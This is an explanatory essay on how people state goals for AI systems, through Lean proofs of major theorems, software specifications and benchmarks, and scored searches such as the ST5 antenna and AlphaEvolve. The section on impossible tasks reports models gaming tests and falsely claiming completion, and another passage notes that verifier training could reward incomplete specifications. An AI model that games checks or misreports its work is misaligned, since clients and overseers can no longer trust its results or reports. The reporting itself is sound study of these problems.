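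Kevin Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem. His blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) describes his attempt to check the result. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a bigger machine. For a job that mathematicians had expected to take years, W was one line and A was a full check that takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores.

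The agents also wrote thousands of intermediate statements, and some were false. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine, but another caught the error by computing that case. Mistakes like this waste effort but can't spoil the final result, so only the final statement has to match what the client wants. Nobody can prove a false lemma in a sound system, and if a lemma is weaker than its author intended, the later steps that need the full strength will fail.

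Two months later, the company Axiom Math finished a larger job, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Scientific American called the theorem itself "quite simple" in 2015, but the original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, use its history to study the role of trust and consensus in mathematics. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve, along with many misprints and dropped assumptions, all of which remained after decades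 of expert reading.

Both projects started from proofs that people had already written, whereas the November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP were new. The theorem concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. Both pick one number from each row without using a column twice, multiply the picks, and repeat this for every possible set of picks. The *permanent* adds all the products, while the *determinant* adds half of them and subtracts the rest. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. As Naru News explains in *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026), the determinant is quick to compute, but the best known method for the permanent takes work that keeps doubling as the table grows. The theorem rules out any method for the permanent whose number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the table's size.

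The statement of VP ≠ VNP is tiny compared with either proof. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. OpenAI's proof, which appeared less than four hours later, has about 440,000 lines, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The sixfold difference suggests that line counts depend on how an AI writes as well as on how hard the theorem is.

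### Two ways to misstate Fermat

Buzzard gives an example of how even a one-line goal can go wrong. Suppose a client writes "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ." Many people start the natural numbers at 1, but Lean starts them at 0, which makes the statement false because, for example, 0³ + 5³ = 5³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful sentence but will reject every attempt to prove it. An AI might soon return the counterexample, and the client can then require a, b and c to be positive.

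Now suppose the client adds that condition but types "n > c" where they meant "n > 2". The new statement is true and takes only a few lines to prove. Let b be the larger of a and b. If c is no larger than b, then aⁿ + bⁿ is bigger than cⁿ. Otherwise c is at least b + 1, so

cⁿ ≥ (b + 1)ⁿ ≥ bⁿ + n·bⁿ⁻¹.

Because n is greater than c, it is also greater than b, so n·bⁿ⁻¹ is greater than bⁿ. Hence cⁿ is greater than bⁿ + bⁿ, which is at least aⁿ + bⁿ, so the two sides can't be equal.

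Lean would accept this proof, and its report would look the same as for the real theorem. The client finds out that a statement claims too much when no proof arrives, but if it claims too little, a proof arrives quickly and the client may mistake it for success.

### Erdős problems with easy readings

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, many of them in a sentence or two, and a public website now collects them. In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's system Aristotle on a Lean version of problem 124. The problem starts from a few whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, and asks whether every large enough number is a sum of distinct powers of them. When 1 is subtracted from each starting number, the reciprocals of the results must add up to at least 1. (For 3, 4 and 7, ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ is exactly 1.) Aristotle found a proof, and Lean confirmed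 that it was correct.

The Lean version counted 1 as a power, since any number to the power zero is 1. Erdős and three co-authors had published a harder version in 1996 that excluded those 1s. Without them, the starting numbers must also have no common factor because, for example, sums of powers of even numbers are always even. Aristotle's proof did not address the harder version. The discrepancy was not simply a typing mistake, since Erdős had posed the question again later without making clear which version he meant.

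Problem 728 had a worse defect. It asks for infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b at least some fixed fraction of n, such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. (Here n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.) Setting a = n makes the two products identical, and any large enough b then meets the other conditions. Someone had to notice this loophole before the problem was worth delegating. The version that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle proved in January 2026 excludes it by also requiring a and b to stay a fixed fraction below n.

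In the same month, Google DeepMind researchers led by Tony Feng reported how often this happens. They ran an AI system called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that the website listed as open. Experts graded 200 of its candidate solutions and judged 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had evidently meant. The other 50 correctly answered some other reading of the words, often a trivial one.

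These proofs were in ordinary language, so human graders checked them instead of Lean, but Lean would also have accepted valid proofs of the wrong readings. Easy readings are overrepresented among the "solved" problems because of how the problems were chosen. Open problems have usually resisted several attempts, so an AI is unlikely to solve the intended version but may quickly solve a version that is accidentally easy. Stronger systems will solve more of the intended problems, which should improve the ratio of intended to unintended solutions, but they will also find loopholes that weaker systems missed.

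### Checking the translation

Most mathematicians write in ordinary language, and someone has to translate their statements into Lean. In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle, another formal language. Current models do far better, but translating correctly is not always easy for people either. For ConsistencyCheck, a 2025 benchmark, experts reviewed formal statements that humans had written for earlier tests and found errors of meaning in 38.5% of the statements from one test.

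A formal proof can also accompany a paper without covering its main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of 290 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it. (The release also shows why the checking is worth having. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.)

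Google DeepMind similarly warns that Lean has checked the proofs in *Formal Papers*, its collection of machine-translated papers, but that people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful to the originals. In a 2025 discussion among Lean users, recorded in the Zulip Chat Archive, a member of one AI formalisation team described checking the critical statements by hand as an important part of supervising the agent.

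For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means reading one line about ordinary arithmetic. For the classification of finite simple groups, Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of all 26 exceptional groups that fit into no infinite family, most of which Mathlib still lacks. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the exceptional groups. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib already contains.

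Buzzard thinks that by far the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof does rule out a faulty definition that leaves a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and have no proof. But a faulty definition that let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove. To exclude that, somebody has to read the 5,600 lines or prove further facts about each group, such as its exact size. W is still small beside the 43.1 million lines of proof, but it has grown from a single sentence to days of expert reading.

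### What mathematicians want besides truth

In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that could find proofs quickly. He suggested that mathematicians could leave all their thinking about yes-or-no questions to such a machine. The restriction to yes-or-no questions is important because mathematicians can want more than the answer. They had been confident for three decades that the answer to Fermat's question was "no solutions", and many were still working on the theorem because they wanted better explanations of it and tools that would help with other problems.

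Anthropic's proof helps them little in that respect. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with the Imperial project's work, and the first drawback Claude listed was "Not readable as mathematics". The published files contain no comments. About 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files exactly copy statements in other files. Several famous theorems appear only in the restricted form that this argument needs. A routine update of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files. Mathlib would not accept the code as it stands, and its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI wrote for them.

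The one-line goal included none of these qualities. Imperial's project, which aims for a library that people can read and reuse, is still unfinished after two years. An AI can serve that goal better if someone asks for it. In November 2026 Axiom released 16 million lines covering the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the release as a library whose definitions researchers and AI agents can import into new proofs. But no program can certify that a definition is fruitful. Mathematicians find that out over years, by seeing which theorems it makes easier to prove.

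In 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明*, the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur says the advance in the VP ≠ VNP proofs goes far beyond earlier techniques and is a powerful tool whose range of use needs more study. People must understand the ideas to do that study, which is why Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, considers a proof in ordinary language essential even when a full Lean proof exists. Kulkarni's AI research system has separate reviewers for correctness and novelty, since an argument can be correct and still add nothing interesting.

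### What a conference changed

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. For years, researchers submitting papers to it had the fairly simple goal of proving an important new theorem. A good paper was also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Anyone who could prove such a theorem almost certainly understood it, could explain it to colleagues and had ideas about what to try next, so the organisers did not have to ask for those things.

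STOC's programme committee, explaining the rules for 2027, writes that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. The committee expected talks whose speakers could not answer basic questions about their own papers. It also feared a surge in submissions. The two previous conferences had received about 800 each, and STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665.

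STOC's call for papers therefore requires more than a theorem. It limits each author to five papers, requires named human authors who take responsibility for the work, and makes submissions public. Authors may use AI to prepare a paper if they disclose substantial use. They must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the result, its context and the ideas behind the proof.

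The video is meant to provide evidence that the authors understand their work, and it may not be used to correct an error or supply a missing proof. STOC's instructions now permit reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits, even if the paper correctly proves an important theorem.

The committee calls the rules experiments, and they have obvious weaknesses. An author could rehearse an AI-written explanation without understanding it, and a shy expert could give a bad talk. The new requirement also relies on judgement, which takes time. Watching 1,665 videos of 20 minutes would take 555 hours, or more than five and a half hours for each of the committee's 99 members, and STOC does not require its reviewers to watch them.

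## A software specification as the goal

A software client might hope to use proof checkers as mathematicians now do. The client would state what a program must do, and an AI would write both the program and a proof that it does it. Proof checking works as well for programs as for theorems, but the statement is harder to get. Mathematicians had agreed for centuries on what Fermat's Last Theorem meant, while nobody has a ready-made statement of what a new booking system should do.

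### Four ways to ask for a program

*Program synthesis* is the automatic generation of a program from a description of what it should do. Suppose a client wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. The simplest description is an example: given 3, 1, 2, return 1, 2, 3. Many programs fit this example. One returns 1, 2, 3 whatever the input. Another sorts properly but drops repeated numbers, which the client won't notice until a list contains two 5s. More examples exclude more wrong programs, but no finite set of examples excludes them all.

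Tests are small programs that run a candidate program and check its output. They don't need the right answer in advance. For example, a test can give a sorting program ten thousand random lists and check that each output is in ascending order. But it covers only the inputs it tries and the properties its author thought of.

A formal specification usually consists of a *precondition*, which defines the inputs the program has to handle, and a *postcondition*, which defines the acceptable outputs for each of them. A *verifier* then checks a proof that the program meets the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition. The client still has to find out whether the specification matches what they wanted.

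A request in ordinary language, such as "sort these", takes almost no effort to write but leaves nearly every detail unspecified. A language model has to guess whether the client wants descending order, or wants "item 9" before "item 10", which alphabetical order would reverse.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines when a specification matches the request. Let R be the set of input-output pairs the client would accept, and S the set the formal specification accepts. The specification is *faithful* if S = R. A verifier can certify a wrong program if S contains a pair outside R, and may reject a correct one if R contains a pair outside S.

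They illustrate this with a program that looks up a number in a sorted list and returns the first position where it occurs, or −1 if it is missing. One faulty specification omits the condition that the list is sorted. Another rejects −1, so the program has no right answer when the number is missing. A third accepts any position where the number occurs. In the fourth, the precondition requires every item to be larger than the one before, which rules out lists with repeats. This fault is easy to miss. In a list without repeats, any matching position is also the first, so a program that returned any match would pass the verifier but give wrong answers on lists with repeats.

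### Sorting a list

"The output is in ascending order" is an incomplete description of sorting, though it sounds complete. A program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies it, because an empty list has no two items out of order.

The client can also require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that every value occurs equally often in both. For plain numbers, these two conditions allow exactly one output for each input.

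When the items are records, several outputs may be both sorted and a permutation of the input. A client who sorts orders by the customer's surname may want the orders from two Smiths to stay in the sequence in which they were placed. Computer scientists call such a sort *stable*. One condition expresses this: for each surname, the records with that surname form the same list, in the same order, before and after sorting. Any output that meets this condition is automatically a permutation of the input, so the client can replace the permutation requirement with it, which makes the specification stronger without making it longer.

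The specification still allows a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a computer that tried a billion a second could need 77 years. To exclude such a program, the client might limit the number of comparisons to a fixed multiple of n log n for n items. This condition is short, but preconditions and postconditions only relate inputs to outputs, so someone also has to define what counts as a comparison and how to tally them. A limit on memory needs similar definitions.

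Each of these lines in the specification makes the program much harder to write. A stable sort that is slow on long lists takes a few lines of code. A stable, fast sort that needs room for a second copy of the list takes about twenty. A stable, fast sort that needs only a small, fixed amount of extra memory can take hundreds of lines. The specification stays far shorter than the program, so sorting is a good task to delegate once somebody has thought of the conditions.

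### When the specification catches up with the program

MD5 is a procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint through a long, fixed series of scrambling steps. Nobody knows a shorter way to specify the right fingerprint than to describe those steps. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides handwritten Lean specifications for 161 of 164 standard programming exercises. MD5 is one of the three it leaves out, because a specification of MD5 would have had to describe the exact computation. Similarly, if the tax rules for a payroll program have a hundred exceptions, the specification has to list all hundred, and the program does little more than apply them.

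Most small functions fall between sorting and MD5. In the 189 Lean tasks in *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the median program has 9 lines and the median specification has 4. The longest program has 38 lines, while the longest specification has 62.

Short specifications can take a long time to write. Thakur and colleagues' annotators needed 25 minutes on average to write each one, plus 15 minutes to review each other's work, and some specifications took more than an hour. One of the exercises asks whether a list reads the same backwards and adds up to no more than a given limit. A programmer could code that in a couple of minutes, so in the cost formula W alone would exceed P. Some of the annotators' time went into following a benchmark rule that forbade specifications from revealing how to compute the answer. Ordinary clients don't have to follow that rule, so they can write a slow,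 obvious program and ask for a fast one that always gives the same output.

Even spending 40 minutes on each specification did not make them reliable. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit the collection and found 80 of the 161 specifications arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings one by one and accepted them all. In 48 cases the annotators had made a mistake in writing the Lean code, such as writing "P and Q" where they meant "if P then Q". In another 21 they had misread the exercise.

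These results support Wentworth's remark that formalising what he wants can take as much work as coding it, at least for small functions, where a specification must cover the same few cases as the program. The remark applies less well when the hard part is how the program works and the client cares only about what it does.

### The seL4 kernel

A *kernel* is the core of an operating system. It divides up the computer's memory and controls which programs can communicate with each other. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that the kernel seL4 matches its specification. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* lists 200,000 lines of proof, covering 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code. Design, coding and verification together took about 25 person-years.

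The top-level specification has about 4,900 lines and took about four person-months to develop. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years, so W was about a sixth of P. Almost all the remaining effort, some 20 person-years, went into the proof and the tools for it. The team thought it could repeat the whole project in less than ten person-years.

Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. An earlier stage of the proof had also led the team to make about 300 changes to the specification, many because the design itself contained bugs. As Brooks would have expected, the specification was not complete until people had tried to build something that met it.

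The proof shows only that the code matches the specification, so any mistake in the specification carries over into the verified kernel. The seL4 project therefore still tests its verified code to check that it behaves as people expect, and calls this "testing the specification".

### Cheaper proofs and incomplete specifications

In 2025, proof was still the hardest part for AI too. On Ye and colleagues' tasks, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6%, faithful specifications for 52.3% and valid proofs for 4.9%, with one attempt at each. The best systems Thakur and colleagues tested completed one of 161 tasks from start to finish.

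By May 2026 agents could do most of that work. Sosso and colleagues gave the same 161 tasks to agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct for 92.3% of the tasks whose official specification was sound. When the agents wrote their own specifications, Claude produced a proved program with a defensible specification for 96.2% of the feasible tasks. The agents judged which specifications were defensible, and the researchers inspected Claude's judgements. The newer agents had better tools and more time than the 2025 systems, so better models account for only part of the gain. Still, for small programs, AI can now write the proofs, which took by far the most work in seL4.

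Specifications now limit the agents more than proofs do. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), a study of specification writing in Lean, calls the difference between a formal specification and what the user meant the "intent gap" and treats it as a key challenge for verified code.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with 400 tasks in four programming languages. The model received a request in ordinary language, wrote its own specification and then wrote a program, which a verifier checked against that specification. A separate automatic procedure compared the specification with a hidden list of requirements that the researchers had written by hand. Across four models, 71.0% of programs passed the verifier, but only 44.1% both passed and had a specification that covered every requirement. In more than a quarter of attempts, the program passed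 even though its specification missed at least one requirement.

The results for Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest of the four, vary a great deal by language. Each row covers 100 tasks.

| Language | Passed with the model's own specification | Passed and covered every requirement | Passed with the researchers' specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 73 | 30 | 87 |
| Java | 90 | 65 | 96 |
| Rust | 96 | 68 | 98 |
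| Python | 79 | 76 | 95 |

C is probably worst because its specifications must also cover details such as which parts of memory a function may change, and people rarely mention these in a request. The last column shows how well delegation works when somebody else has supplied W. When the model could also use the verifier's error messages to revise its program, it reached 91 in C and 100 in each of the other languages.

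More thorough specifications can lower the pass rate. When Qian and colleagues had Kimi K2.7 Code list the individual requirements before formalising them, its Rust specifications covered 76% of the hidden requirements instead of 70%, but the number of programs that passed fell from 91 to 60. A developer who trained a model to pass the verifier against its own specifications would therefore reward it for leaving requirements out of them.

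Agarwal and colleagues tested specification writing separately, with 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The site's users try to break each other's solutions with awkward inputs, and the researchers used these inputs to look for faults in the specifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and GPT-5.3 Codex's did for 57.8%. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77% if the tests had checked only that its specifications accepted valid cases. So for about a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted all the valid cases but also some invalid ones.

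GPT-5.3 Codex wrote correct Python solutions to 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. For those 153 problems, producing a right answer was easier for the model than describing one. It was probably trained on far more Python than Verus, the specification language in the study, so unfamiliar notation may explain part of the difference. The model was also an unreliable judge of its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that were wrong.

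### Tests that are too strict or too lax

Most software has no formal specification, and developers rely on tests instead. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of AI coding, also relies on tests. Its 500 tasks come from real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. The AI receives a description of a fault and the code from before it was fixed, and its repair counts if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate task.

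In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model struggled with, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500.

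In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the description, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the description. In one of these cases, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, but the task description covered only one.

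Some models passed such tests because their training data included the answers. One task's tests require a setting called edit_only that the task description doesn't mention. In its reasoning on this task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had introduced the setting around version 4.1. A high score on a badly specified task may therefore show only that the model had learned the missing requirements in training.

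Tests can also be too lax. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of such projects to review changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The changes came from agents of 2024 and 2025, which could not respond to reviewers' comments as a human programmer would, so METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on what the agents can do. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

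Newer benchmarks try to measure what maintainers care about. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, ask whether a project's maintainer would merge the AI's change into the project. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that hidden tests still count, but graders also use a checklist written by maintainers, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, tidiness and the project's conventions. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, kept the same question in version 2.0, released in October 2026.

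Experts write a checklist for each task of what they would normally judge by eye, which brings the stated test closer to the intended goal. This raises W again. It also ties the score to one group's preferences, since another project's maintainers might merge code that these experts would refuse.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Researchers can make a coding task impossible by changing a test so that it contradicts the instructions. For example, they might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers and add a test that passes only if the function returns "false" for 7. An AI can pass the test by adding a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7. It would serve the client better by reporting that the task can't be done as stated.

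*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from developers' evaluations of their own models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. Both companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

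Anthropic also ran its tasks with an added instruction not to game the tests. This cut Opus 4.7's rate of gaming the tests from 45% to 12.5%, while the rate for the previous version, Opus 4.6, fell only from 45% to 37.5%. The newer model was much better at following the written constraint, but without it, was no better than Opus 4.6 at inferring that the client wouldn't want cheating.

False reports of success also make a client's easiest check, asking the AI whether it has finished, unreliable. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and a model that cheats on them may behave well on tasks it can do. But a client with a hard request often doesn't know whether it is possible.

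### Filling in what nobody wrote

Specification takes less work per program when clients can reuse the result. If a specification takes W hours to write and serves m programs, that is W/m hours per program. Programmers have used the conditions for a stable sort for decades, and anyone who wants a faster version for a new chip can copy those conditions. Developers can likewise rewrite parts of seL4 for speed and prove that the new code meets the same specification. Reuse helps most with the parts that many clients share, such as sorting, encryption and file formats, and least with whatever makes one client's request unusual, which corresponds to the novel decisions in Liang's model.

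Clients can also start with a rough specification and improve it as faults appear. AI makes this easier, as Sosso and colleagues' audit shows. The agents supported their complaints with arguments or counterexamples, so the specification writers could confirm errors they had missed when reviewing each other's work.

However, trying to write programs and prove them correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. For most of the others, the agents proved a program correct against the faulty version, and this happened more often when the fault made the specification weaker. The misstated versions of Fermat's Last Theorem showed the same asymmetry. The agents found most of the errors by writing a second specification from the same description and trying to prove that the two were equivalent. A client could also have an AI write two specifications independently and ask where they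 disagree. Answering a question such as "what should happen if the list is empty?" takes much less work than writing a specification, but the comparison won't reveal an omission that both specifications share.

A language model can also fill gaps from its knowledge of what people usually mean. Sosso and colleagues' results suggest that it fills them sensibly but can't always tell which sensible reading the client intended. Over two runs on the 80 tasks with sound official specifications, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 77 but matched the official one for only 61. Adding sample uses and test cases in the second run did not bring Claude's specifications closer to the official ones, though it helped the other two models.

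The researchers then asked Claude to list all the reasonable readings of 105 tasks whose official specifications it had not matched in the second run. It produced 290 readings, and only 15 were equivalent to the official specification. That figure understates Claude's performance, because most of the 105 official specifications were faulty. Claude found the official reading for nine of the 24 tasks with sound specifications.

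Just over half of the disagreements the researchers classified concerned edge cases in the permitted input. For example, a request for the largest number in a list leaves open what to return for an empty list. Zero and an error message are both defensible, and many clients would be happy with either. But if a billing system reads the zero as a real amount, the client needs the AI to ask first, which the agents in *AM-Bench* seldom did.

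## A scoring program as the goal in engineering design

An antenna's quality is a matter of degree, unlike the correctness of a proof. A client who wants a good antenna can write a program that scores each design and have a computer search for the design that scores best. NASA engineers did this for a real mission in the early 2000s, and researchers have since used language models to extend the method to mathematics, chip design and software.

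### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission used three satellites, each about half a metre across and carrying two antennas, to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the mission's requirements for the antenna. It had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide, and reflect little of the signal back into the cable at two frequencies. It also needed a *gain* of at least 0 dBic at every angle between 40° and 80° from its axis, which means radiating at least as strongly at those angles as an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

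The team used an *evolutionary algorithm*, which scores a population of designs, favours the better ones, and alters and combines them to make the next generation. Each design was a small computer program for building one arm, with instructions such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle", and the arm could branch. The software then made three copies of the arm to complete a four-armed antenna.

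The scoring program multiplied three factors, and lower scores were better:

F = reflection × shortfall × outliers.

The reflection factor rose steeply as the antenna approached the permitted limits, and stopped improving once reflection was very low. For the shortfall factor, the program sampled the gain every 5° around the antenna, at angles from 40° to 90° from its axis. The factor was 1 plus a tenth of the total amount by which the samples fell below 0.5 dBic. The engineers set this threshold above the required 0 dBic to leave some headroom, because the simulator was imperfect. The outlier factor added a further 0.1 for each sample that fell below 0 dBic.

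A standard physics program called NEC4 simulated each candidate. Simulating the whole satellite would have taken too long, so the engineers treated its surface as an infinite metal sheet, and later rechecked good designs on a plate the size and shape of the satellite's top. Workshops don't bend wire perfectly, so the program also simulated each design several times with small random changes to its joints and wire thickness, and counted only the worst result.

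The winning antenna had an odd, organic look, and the team thought an expert would probably not have designed it. They built it and tested it in a chamber that absorbs stray reflections. The gain met the requirement, but the antenna's own reflection was slightly too high, which the team blamed on a mismatch in the test equipment.

### A new orbit and a human rival

During the final tests, a change of launch vehicle moved the mission to a much lower orbit. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that the antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the ideal antenna's strength, at angles from 0° to 40°. A symmetrical four-armed antenna radiates nothing straight along its axis (0°), so no design in that family could meet the new requirement. The scoring program had ignored those angles, so it would still have given the finished antenna the same excellent score.

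The engineers switched to a single arm and rewrote the score. They gave each of 19 angles its own target, minimum and two weights, one per frequency, for 76 numbers in all. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so the team replaced the outlier factor with a penalty for gain that varied around the antenna. They had a new design and prototype within a month. The new antenna flew on 22 March 2006 and became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

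The mission had also hired a contractor, who designed a more conventional antenna from four helical wires. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas reached 38% efficiency, a pair with one of each kind reached 80%, and a pair of evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the contractor's took about five.

The efficiency figures somewhat overstate the evolved antenna's advantage, because the two teams had different aims. Besides the requirements, the mission's managers had issued a "desired" pattern with a stronger signal towards 90°. The contractor aimed for that pattern, while Lohn and colleagues left it out of their score. The contractor's design missed part of the written requirement, but the managers accepted it, so even a specification full of exact numbers only approximated what they wanted.

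### The knowledge in the score

The search needed no example of a good antenna, but writing its score required expertise in antennas, not just knowing that the satellites had to communicate with the ground. The engineers chose the four-armed family from experience with wire antennas. They also knew which simplifications the simulator could tolerate, how much margin to leave, and that a good design must still work when it is built imperfectly.

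In the cost formula, P was five person-months and delegation took three, including construction, which is a real but modest saving. Computers did the searching, so people spent their time on the set-up, the score and the building. The redesign was quicker because the team could keep most of its work. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, NASA's later summary, describes the changes as minimal. The team also did not have to work out how to compute a radiation pattern from a wire's shape, because the simulator that does this was written long before the project, for antenna designers in general.

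The search found how to bend the wire. The engineers' knowledge did not cover this, and experts would probably have missed it.

### AlphaEvolve

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which replaces the random alterations of older evolutionary algorithms with suggestions from a language model. Its predecessor FunSearch (2023) had already done this, but could evolve only a single short function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, divide the labour in the same way as the antenna project: the human defines "What?" and the system works out "How?". The user supplies a rough first program and a scoring function. The system then repeats a loop:

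1. It picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model with their scores.
2. The model proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring function runs the new program and scores the result.
4. The system stores the program, and good ones become material for later rounds.

Users can order tests from easiest to hardest so that weak candidates fail early. This lowers A, the effort needed to check one candidate.

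For mathematical problems, the evolving program is usually a method of searching for an object rather than the object itself. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) might give each program 100 seconds to search and score it by the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then set off millions of quick trials.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method requires. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of 67 mathematical problems and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but his team took a day or two,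 in fields where they were not experts.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the system had designed a circuit for Google's next AI chips, as well as quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. In two days it found better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, which had previously taken people months. Others have copied the method, and one open-source version, *CodeEvolve* (2025), equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

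Estimates of W for these projects vary widely. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out scoring that would guide the system towards valid solutions. Part of the difference may be that Georgiev and colleagues could adapt one problem's scoring code to similar problems. The first version of a score can also be quick to write but need a lot of repair.

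Expert advice also affected the results. One problem asks for as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but months of searching had not produced them. Georgiev and colleagues advised AlphaEvolve that the best pattern was probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edge, and it found 112 after a few days. They report that the system always did much better for a user who knew the subject.

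### The CUDA Engineer

Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, execute small programs called *kernels* (unrelated to the kernels of Lean and seL4). Scoring a kernel looks easy, because a program can compare the kernel's output with that of a trusted version and then time the kernel.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as the standard versions for 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those tasks. It also reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

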